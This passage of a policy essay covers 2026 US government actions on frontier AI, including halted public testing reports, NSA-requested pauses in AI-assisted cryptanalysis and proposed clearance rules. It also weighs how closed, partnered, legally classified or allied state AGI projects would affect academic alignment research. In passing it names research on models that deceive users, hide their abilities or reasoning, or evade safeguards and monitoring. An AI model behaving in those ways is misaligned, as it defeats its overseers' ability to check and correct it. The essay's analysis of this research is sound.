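The interruption was temporary. Within five months, in November, Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2, a public successor to one of the two models. But even a short interruption can ruin an experiment that needs the same model from start to finish. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, a professor might have kept access while foreign doctoral students in the same group lost it.

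### Government tests without public results

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, used to publish some of its findings. It released evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and warned that some of the models had serious security flaws.

An executive order of June 2, 2026, told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (recounted in Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

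Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in a June 26 letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that foreign governments might steal American technology, but argued that open findings help later researchers and the private groups that test models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

Secrecy makes sense for a report that shows how a model breaks into a particular kind of system, because attackers could use it as a guide. There is less reason to keep CAISI's work on DeepSeek secret, since anyone can download DeepSeek's models and look for the same flaws, and a public warning helps companies that might otherwise have used the models.

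CAISI had still not resumed publishing by November 8, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. By then the administration had renamed it CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had lost two directors since April, one within days of being hired, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

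Critics feared that the White House might soften findings that embarrassed the AI industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the unit more influence and money. Neither group can easily test its prediction while the reports stay private.

The White House also withheld the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalized in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the framework, outside researchers can't tell whether the government checks if a model deceives its users, for example,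 or only whether it can hack.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6 that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime but mostly approved of it, because he thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models. A unit with CAISI's budget would struggle to compete. But the NSA's expertise is in codes and computer security, so it may be less well prepared to judge whether a model has goals its developers didn't intend.

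### The pause in cryptography research

The NSA's most unusual intervention of the year concerned encryption. VandeHei reports that, in private talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

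The public learned of this in stages. On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, one of the main foundations of post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. On December 2 the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The NSA and two other agencies also said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

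*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to remove several methods, including some that websites and software makers use widely, but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. Outside cryptographers therefore knew that somebody had found weaknesses, but not which methods had them.

Reports that the companies had paused their research appeared in the same week and don't fully agree. The Information reported on November 30 that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential breakthroughs. On December 3, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop and leave any further research to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the request was already weeks old, and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed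 or denied it by December 4.

Reuters reported on December 6 that Google had paused too. Its story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two unnamed people who said that Google's research had almost stopped in November. One of them also said that Anthropic had been on hold since October. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all the companies had done as the administration asked. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) places the order to stop just before the December 2 warning, which is hard to reconcile with its own statement that the companies had paused in October and November at the NSA's request.

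In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They announced no pause, but said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

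The statement is weak evidence against a pause, because the companies didn't deny one either. They had consulted the government about what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies' and the administration's statements that day as coordinated, after a week in which mixed messages had confused even cybersecurity experts. The White House circulated the companies' statement with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called the companies' cooperation essential to national security.

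But the companies also said they currently test their models' cryptographic abilities, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. Perhaps they had stopped looking for new attacks but were still testing models before release. Or they may have been describing their normal policy and leaving out an interruption that the NSA wanted to keep quiet.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming the government's role. On a December 6 podcast, he said that the government was right to decide how such work was done and "who sees what when". Based on the reports, the NSA probably asked for a pause, and at least OpenAI and Anthropic probably stopped some of their work. The evidence that Google paused is weaker because it comes only from Reuters' two sources.

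### The NSA's proposed rules

According to the same two sources, the NSA was also considering longer-lasting restrictions:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptography research.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-assisted codebreaking.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

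The NSA had shared these proposals with the companies. Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally controlled exports of American cryptography. According to Reuters, a clearance requirement would be the government's strictest restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when it tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs.

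The government has a serious reason for caution. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can, so a new attack on encryption could expose years of old secrets as well as future ones. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials also feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to get closer to breaking encryption. That risk is an argument for pausing the research rather than only keeping its results secret, because an attack can't be stolen if nobody has developed it.

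A delay would also give people time to replace vulnerable systems. Another executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. A pause of a few months would therefore help the companies more than the agencies, unless the agencies moved much faster.

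The main objection to the restrictions is that foreign researchers would continue their work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters. One source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones.

Soghoian is probably right in the long run, but British intelligence and IBM both kept major results in cryptography secret for years, so a temporary monopoly is possible. A similar lead today would give governments and companies time to replace most vulnerable systems, but it is unlikely to last that long because rivals now have models that can search for the same results. Rivals also know there is something to find, which academic cryptographers didn't know in 1970.

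The clearance rule could also exclude many of the people doing the research. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict important work to American staff. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. Foreign scientists faced similar barriers during the Cold War, but they could usually tell in advance that a project was secret, whereas under this rule they could lose access to a discovery after making it.

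Wheatley also quotes Soghoian's concern about the NSA's two jobs, protecting American communications and spying on foreign ones: "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". If the agency saw every finding first, it could use a weakness for spying before anyone fixed it. The Dual_EC_DRBG affair is a good reason to worry about this. But in this case the NSA told the public to upgrade sooner than even the companies had expected, so it seems to have given at least some priority to defense.

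*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) offered a middle position on December 4. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. She thought researchers who find a threat to a system in use should disclose it carefully, since people may need time to assess and fix the problem. But she distinguished careful disclosure from slowing the research itself. She argued that cryptography has become trustworthy because people have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

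Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as she disclosed, so she has an interest in public confidence in cryptography. Her argument is convincing for weaknesses that somebody else would soon find anyway, but less so for an attack so difficult that only two or three companies could discover it in the next few years, because finding it early could create a danger before most people were ready to respond. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows enough to tell which kind they found.

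The proposals would go much further than the voluntary review that the Public Cryptography Study Group recommended in 1981. That system left academics free to choose their research and to ignore the NSA's advice. A clearance requirement would restrict who could do the research, and Reuters' sources described no way to appeal. The NSA's first look at findings is closer to the 1981 system, but a company might have to share a result long before it had a paper to publish. The agency's task is also easier than it was in 1981, when it had to persuade dozens of professors and several journals to cooperate, and most of them did not depend on it. By 2026 it could reach much of the most advanced work by talking to three companies.

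### What changed for universities and for alignment research

None of these reports describes the government asking a professor to stop working on something. Some of the restrictions still affected university researchers directly, because they are customers of the companies involved. Others only reduced what they could learn:

| Measure | Effect on university researchers | Effect on alignment research |
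|---|---|---|
| Export controls on two models, June | Direct: all customers lost access | Direct for any group studying those models |
| End of CAISI's public reports, June | Less information | Less information about frontier models |
| Classified cyber tests and the unpublished framework, June to December | Less information | Unclear, because the framework is secret |
| Companies' pause in cryptography research, from about October | Fewer results to learn from | None known |
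| Safeguards against finding new attacks, December | Direct for cryptographers who use the companies' models | Small |
| Proposed clearances, December | Possible for academics who work with the companies | None as described |

The safeguards may matter more to academic cryptographers than the pause does. A professor can still look for weaknesses with pencil and paper or an open-weight model, but the best commercial models may now refuse to help. If cryptographers now work most productively with a frontier model rather than just a modest computer, the government can slow open research by influencing a few companies, without a law restricting what professors publish.

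Alignment researchers lost less. Only the June order clearly took away something they might have been using, and it would have most affected those partway through a study of one of the two models. The end of CAISI's reports removed an independent check on companies' claims about their models, but most alignment researchers' methods don't depend on that check. The new safeguards could interfere with a few studies, such as a test of whether a model hides its ability to break codes.

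In the podcast, Altman called encryption a special case because the government has a strong interest in it. That is some reason to think similar restrictions won't automatically spread to alignment. The NSA has made and broken codes since it was founded, while research on keeping a model honest would not obviously help it read a foreign government's messages. But alignment researchers also study how models evade safeguards or monitoring, and an agency worried about hostile use of AI could want a first look at those results too.

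## What different state AI projects would do to academic alignment research

The restrictions of 2026 left AI companies in private hands, but some officials and writers want the US government to go further. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

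A government could build frontier models in its own closed program, or partner with companies whose staff have security clearances. It could also classify sensitive AI research wherever it happens, or join its allies in a project that keeps its safety research open. None of these projects exists, so we can only predict their effects on universities.

### Whether the government would take over

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the national security agencies would take over AI research and the largest data centers. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* accepts his main premises about how fast AI will advance but disputes that conclusion. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks nationalization is very unlikely. Buying the AI companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, their owners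 would fight a seizure in court, and the government has had little experience with large nationalizations for decades. But Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he has long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

Some of the strongest calls for nationalization come from the left. Ackerman (*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, 2026) wants the government to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other business. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half of the companies' stock. Somin (*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, 2026) objects that this would violate the Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for property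 it takes, and would give politicians dangerous control over a vital industry. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar free-market case against public ownership and central management.

These writers mostly disagree about who should have power over AI. If the government confiscated a company, it could run it as an open laboratory or a secret one, so the change of owner would not by itself determine what a professor could study.

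### A closed government program

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) analyzes a scenario in which the US government puts all AGI development into a single project under its direct control. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it would be a good idea. The government might use the Defense Production Act to claim most of the necessary computing power, which would effectively stop anyone else from training a frontier model. Experts disagree about whether it could do this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

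Her project would have a separate alignment team for each line of research it pursued, because nobody knows which will succeed. A board of technical experts could stop the project from training a new model, and worried staff could object anonymously through a representative. These precautions are sensible, but nearly everyone who knew enough to object would be working for the project.

A project like this would probably hire professors as well as company staff. It would have jobs for many kinds of alignment researchers, possibly including theorists, who are so few that a handful of job offers could draw all of them out of academia. It would also use AI systems for some of its safety research, so it might need fewer people than older defense programs did.

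Strict security would limit hiring. Belfield writes that employees at many government facilities must be citizens, sometimes native-born, with no close relatives in hostile countries whose governments could threaten them. Employees may need permission to attend a conference abroad, and they work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. He expects such rules to make it much harder for AI companies to recruit and keep staff. Universities might therefore lose mainly American researchers and keep most of the foreign ones, who could not easily consult for the project either.

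Losing access to models would probably do more harm than losing people. If companies could no longer train frontier models, the American models that professors can use would become more outdated every month. The best new ones available to them might soon be Chinese open-weight models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) predicts a milder version, in which classified national security models would develop separately from commercial ones. Professors would then keep roughly the access they have now, though they might not know how far ahead the classified models were. Grogan offers little evidence that such a split would be permanent.

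Several critics have challenged the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Gibbons thinks it usefully draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, but she also cites the point that nothing in the history of nuclear weapons resembles the public release of a powerful AI model. This difference matters to universities because professors can study frontier models only if companies release them or grant special access.

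Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue against racing at all, because a country that races might lose, provoke a war, or build an AI system that nobody can control. They think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so the United States would do better to work on safety, both alone and with other countries. If they are right, a closed program might create the rivalry meant to justify its secrecy.

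Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is more uncertain, but its best guess is that combining the Western projects would be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. It also argues that competing companies have a reason to publish safety work, since it makes them look more responsible than their rivals, and that they employ experts who can expose one another's mistakes. A single project would remove both benefits, and university researchers would have fewer published results from companies to build on.

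### A partnership with cleared companies

Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter program, in which the United States leads, private contractors do the work, and allies pay part of the cost in return for limited access. The government would help find land and electricity for the data centers and would protect them from spies. The companies could still profit from the models.

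The partnership would begin with one trial training run and then grow. Eventually chipmakers might sell the most advanced AI chips to the partnership first, or only to it, and other organizations would get them a generation later. He presents this as a way to concentrate the riskiest training runs in one secure place without banning private ones.

He also compares a private, a national and an allied project on seven desirable properties. He judges the national project the most secure but the worst at avoiding rivalry, conflict and misuse. He ranks the allied partnership first on five of the seven and last on feasibility. These rankings are opinions rather than measurements, but they show that a supporter of state involvement can still think a purely national project is a bad idea.

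A partnership would probably take fewer people from universities than a new government laboratory would, because the companies already have alignment teams. It might also send some people back. A private company normally cannot refuse to employ foreigners unless the government requires it to, but a clearance rule would force it to move many foreign employees off frontier work. Some of those employees would probably take university jobs, in the United States or elsewhere, and bring valuable experience. However, like the mathematicians who came back from the NSA, they might not be allowed to discuss what they had learned.

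Students would lose some opportunities. A doctoral student can now spend a summer at an AI company. Under a partnership, that might require a security clearance, as paid thesis research at MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory did in the 1960s. The company's papers would also have to pass prepublication review, even those on making models honest.

Belfield does provide for outside access to the models. Users in the member countries could send prompts to a central service, or licensed companies and public agencies could hold copies under supervision. A licensed public agency could serve university researchers, who might be better off than they are now as ordinary paying customers if they had enough access to the model's internal calculations. That access would depend on the terms of the license, and security officials would have good reason to keep them narrow.

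### A law that classifies research

The third possibility, a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, would reach even professors who had never dealt with the government. Admiral Inman wanted a similar law for cryptography. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a version for AI. Certain agencies could classify AI research done anywhere in the country, and scientists who published it would face penalties like those for revealing other classified information. The paper gives this as an example of a policy that might reduce catastrophic risks, but doesn't say it should be the priority.

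One historical case supports secrecy. Before the United States had a bomb program, physicists reportedly led by Leo Szilard agreed to hold back results that might help Germany. One unpublished measurement indicated that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Secrecy may therefore have delayed the German program. But the physicists were a small group who mostly agreed about the danger and chose what to withhold, so the case is better evidence for voluntary restraint than for a law requiring secrecy.

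Such a law would face serious constitutional problems. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat academic AI research as protected speech. An order that stops publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, which would be difficult for a paper about a risk from future models. In the 1990s a federal court sided with an academic named Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export license, though that decision does not bind other courts. Congress would also have to pass a new law, since agencies probably lack the authority to restrict publication on their own.

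The government would find it easier to restrict models than papers. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, so a rule requiring companies to get approval before releasing weights would be more likely to survive in court than a similar rule for papers. Even if a university won the right to publish whatever it liked about AI, it could lose access to the open-weight models that many of its alignment researchers study.

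If courts upheld classification, officials would have trouble separating alignment research from research that makes models more powerful. The methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found might help with both alignment and capabilities. George Davida raised a similar objection about cryptography.

Restricting publication is the only one of the four designs that would not require the state to hire anyone. It would harm the field by making some subjects risky for doctoral students, who have to publish a thesis, and for young professors, who have to publish to get tenure. They could avoid the risk by choosing other topics, much as small companies left technologies that the Patent Office had made secret during the Second World War. Contract laboratories would benefit, because their cleared staff could continue research that nobody could publish.

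Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that trying to lock up knowledge about AGI would probably fail and would hold back American progress. The spread of AI research since 2017 supports them on general methods, but it is weaker evidence about a new method that only one company knows.

### An allied project with open safety research

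No plan contains everything an open allied project would need, but several describe parts of it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its proposal on Intelsat, the organization several countries founded to run communications satellites. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and major decisions would also need broad support from the other founding members. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would ban frontier training runs outside it. They would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founding countries so no government could take the model for itself.

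That plan would prevent abuse of the models more than it would help outsiders study them. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* puts more emphasis on shared safety research. He proposes a coalition of companies and countries, starting small, that would work together on alignment and on secure chips and data centers. He calls it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. According to Chatham House, CERN provides equipment that individual countries could not easily afford and brings together scientists from many of them.

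European proposals go further in this direction. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a laboratory whose main purpose would be trustworthy AI, with several competing lines of research and a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* would give control to the member countries, initially European states and partners such as Canada, with two boards of independent experts. The same centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggests different levels of security, so that staff could protect the most sensitive work and do the rest in the open.

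This would work only if people could publish safety research without giving rivals much of an advantage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the product of an international conference of AI scientists, argues that some safety advances offer little competitive advantage, so rivals can share them as Boeing and Airbus share aviation safety information. This seems plausible for tests of whether a model deceives its users, but less so for a training method that makes the model both safer and more useful.

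Belfield points out that CERN is an imperfect comparison because particle physics has few military uses and frontier AI has many. Including allies would also add security risks. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. Forethought worries that an international project would be bureaucratic and might fall behind its competitors. These problems could lead the members to move more and more research into the secure levels, even if they had promised to keep most of it open.

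For university researchers, this is still the most attractive of the four designs. A shared laboratory could offer professors time on computers that few universities can afford and visiting posts that let them keep their jobs and students. Citizens of every member country could take part, but a doctoral student from a country outside the project might have access only to the open work, even at an American university.

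### The five channels compared

The likely effects of each design on universities are:

| Channel | Closed program | Partnership | Classification law | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time hiring | Large loss, mostly of citizens | Smaller loss; some foreign staff may return | Little direct effect | Moderate loss, spread over several countries |
| Part-time work | Only with a clearance | Same, possibly including student internships | Clearance needed for classified topics | Visiting posts, many of them open |
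| Contract laboratories | Likely to grow | Likely to grow | A refuge for secret research | Shared laboratories and computers |
| Open grants | Possible, but for study of older models | Possible, perhaps with supervised access | Possible, probably with review clauses | A main purpose |
| Control of publication | Strict for staff and consultants | Strict for company staff | Reaches any researcher | Strict only for sensitive work |

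The Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon both combined secret programs with open grants. A state AI project could do the same under any of the four designs, but the first three would not require it to.

### The case against secrecy

The best argument that secrecy would damage academic alignment research is that it would limit what researchers could examine. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that in a secret company or government project, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the latest models were aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one might leak information.

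The essay proposes that developers give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally. Developers would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they think a model is safe, and let employees criticize it publicly. The outside researchers could prompt the models without getting a copy of the weights, so developers would not have to give the technology away. The essay estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into studying the models and checking the safety cases.

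The upper end of that estimate seems optimistic. Ten thousand is several times the number of people doing technical alignment work full time worldwide, so most of the researchers would have to come from other fields. Research on a model's internal calculations also requires more access than the ability to send prompts. But even 200 experienced outsiders would greatly outnumber a few dozen insiders, and they would have less reason to reassure the project's leaders.

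The usual objection to openness is that it helps foreign rivals. AI Futures Project answers that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union. A hostile intelligence service would probably learn the main facts anyway, so secrecy would mostly keep those facts from the American public and from scientists who could help. This is a good argument for publishing safety cases and test results, but a weaker one for publishing methods, since a spy who knows that a project has succeeded may still not know how.

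### The case for a state sponsor

Supporters of a state project can reply that access does little for a field with too few people and too little money. Companies pay mainly for research they expect to use. A government could pay for doctoral training, fully open models and research unlikely to lead to a product, as the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission did in other sciences.

Chessen and Martell argue for an AI program like Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. Apollo was public and civilian, and it paid for scholarships, including one that helped Martell's mother get a mathematics degree in 1962. Their program would invest heavily in safety and security research and support technical approaches that companies neglect.

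By their figures, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of the American economy a year, or $100 billion today. If a new program of that size spent 1 percent of its budget on university alignment research, universities would receive $1 billion a year, about 30 times what the four main grant programs for AI safety have offered per year. A state sponsor could therefore transform the field with a small part of its budget, though universities could not spend the money well at first because they have so few supervisors.

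Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest a different way to rebuild public research in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They want the government to turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control, with open models, if the companies fail financially. They also mention turning the companies into university research centers, which would bring back to academia many of the professors the companies have hired. Salaries would follow civil service rules, and employees who wanted higher pay could leave.

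Lower salaries at the largest employers would make it easier for universities to compete for researchers. But the best-paid ones would probably move to the remaining private companies or go abroad, and the plan depends on a financial collapse that hadn't happened by early December 2026. A later government might also decide to make the national laboratory secret if its model was good at breaking into computers.

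Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different research. Theorists and many of the researchers who use open-weight models could work without access to secret models, and for them generous funding would probably make up for a good deal of secrecy. Researchers who want to know whether the strongest models hide their reasoning need access to those models, and a larger grant would not replace it.

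### An illustrative example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 200 professors supervise alignment research and each has four doctoral students. A state project hires 50 of the professors, and nobody replaces them. The field loses 200 of its 800 student places, or about 33 graduates a year if a doctorate takes six years.

The government also starts to give open grants of $20 million a year. If each student costs $100,000 a year, the grants pay for 200 places, as many as the field lost. But the remaining 150 professors would each have to supervise more than five students, on average, to cover all 800. If no professor can supervise more than five, the field has room for only 750 students, and a quarter of the grant money goes unused.

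The table changes one assumption at a time. Funded places are the four for each remaining professor plus those the grants pay for. The number of students is limited to the number of funded places or the number who can be supervised, whichever is lower.

| Assumption changed | Funded places | Places with a supervisor | Students | Graduates a year, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 750 | 750 | 8 fewer |
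| Project hires 25 professors | 900 | 875 | 875 | About 13 more |
| Project hires 100 professors | 600 | 500 | 500 | 50 fewer |
| Grants of $10 million a year | 700 | 750 | 700 | 17 fewer |
| Grants of $40 million a year | 1,000 | 750 | 750 | 8 fewer |
| Each new student costs $150,000 | 733 | 750 | 733 | 11 fewer |
| Professors can supervise only four | 800 | 600 | 600 | 33 fewer |
| Professors can supervise six | 800 | 900 | 800 | No change |

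The number of professors the project hires matters most, followed by the number of students each professor can supervise. Hiring 25 professors instead of 50 leaves room for 125 more students. Doubling the grants adds none, because more money helps only if someone has time to supervise the students it pays for. Kaiser's work on physics suggests that teaching gets worse well before professors have as many students as they can supervise.

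A project could avoid much of the damage by using professors as part-time consultants instead of hiring them full-time. If the same 50 professors worked for it one day a week and could still supervise five students each, the grants would raise the total to 1,000 students, and 33 more would graduate each year than before. But the project would get the equivalent of only ten full-time researchers, and the professors would need clearances for any secret work.

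The academic field in 2026 is smaller than the one in the example, and 40 supervisors with four students each would be closer to the lower estimates of its size. Hiring ten of those supervisors would do proportionally the same damage, and a project that needed 50 could hire every supervisor in the country and still have vacancies.

The example leaves out timing, and including it makes the outlook worse. A professor who accepts a job may leave within months, while a student who starts a six-year degree in the fall of 2027 will graduate in 2033. The example also assumes that universities cannot replace the professors who leave. They could promote recent graduates, but the field already lacks experienced supervisors, and the project would probably be trying to hire the same graduates.

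### Where the comparison with the Cold War is weak

In 1940 most of the scientists the government wanted were at universities. Alignment researchers are spread across companies, nonprofits and universities, and companies have hired some of the most experienced. A state project might therefore take most of its staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with little immediate effect on universities. Universities could still lose researchers later if those companies and the nonprofits looked for replacements. Pay in the field is also already very high, so the government would be less able to use money to attract researchers than it was in the 1940s.

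Citizenship is another difference. The Manhattan Project employed many scientists born abroad. Later secret programs were stricter about citizenship, but they could recruit from a large and growing supply of American graduates. American AI research depends heavily on foreigners, so a closed project that excluded them might take a large share of the Americans in the field. Universities could be left with most of the foreign researchers and few colleagues who were allowed to know what the strongest models could do. If the rules also discouraged foreign students from coming, the field would shrink even though the project had not hired them.

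The comparison's greatest weakness is that a state project could make the object of study itself secret. A physicist without a clearance could still do experiments on atomic nuclei, and a seismologist could record the same earthquakes as the Pentagon. But a frontier model exists only on its developer's computers, so outsiders cannot examine it unless the developer lets them.

Alignment researchers outside the project could still study the similar models that other companies and countries build by related methods. Oceanographers without the Navy's detailed charts likewise worked from Tharp's drawings of the seafloor.

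How much they would lose therefore depends on how well results from open-weight models apply to secret ones. Researchers could start measuring this now by collecting published alignment methods that worked on open models, asking companies to try them on their best internal models, and counting how many still worked. Anthropic's one trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is too little to generalize from, but a few dozen trials would give a much better idea of what university researchers could contribute if the strongest models became secret.
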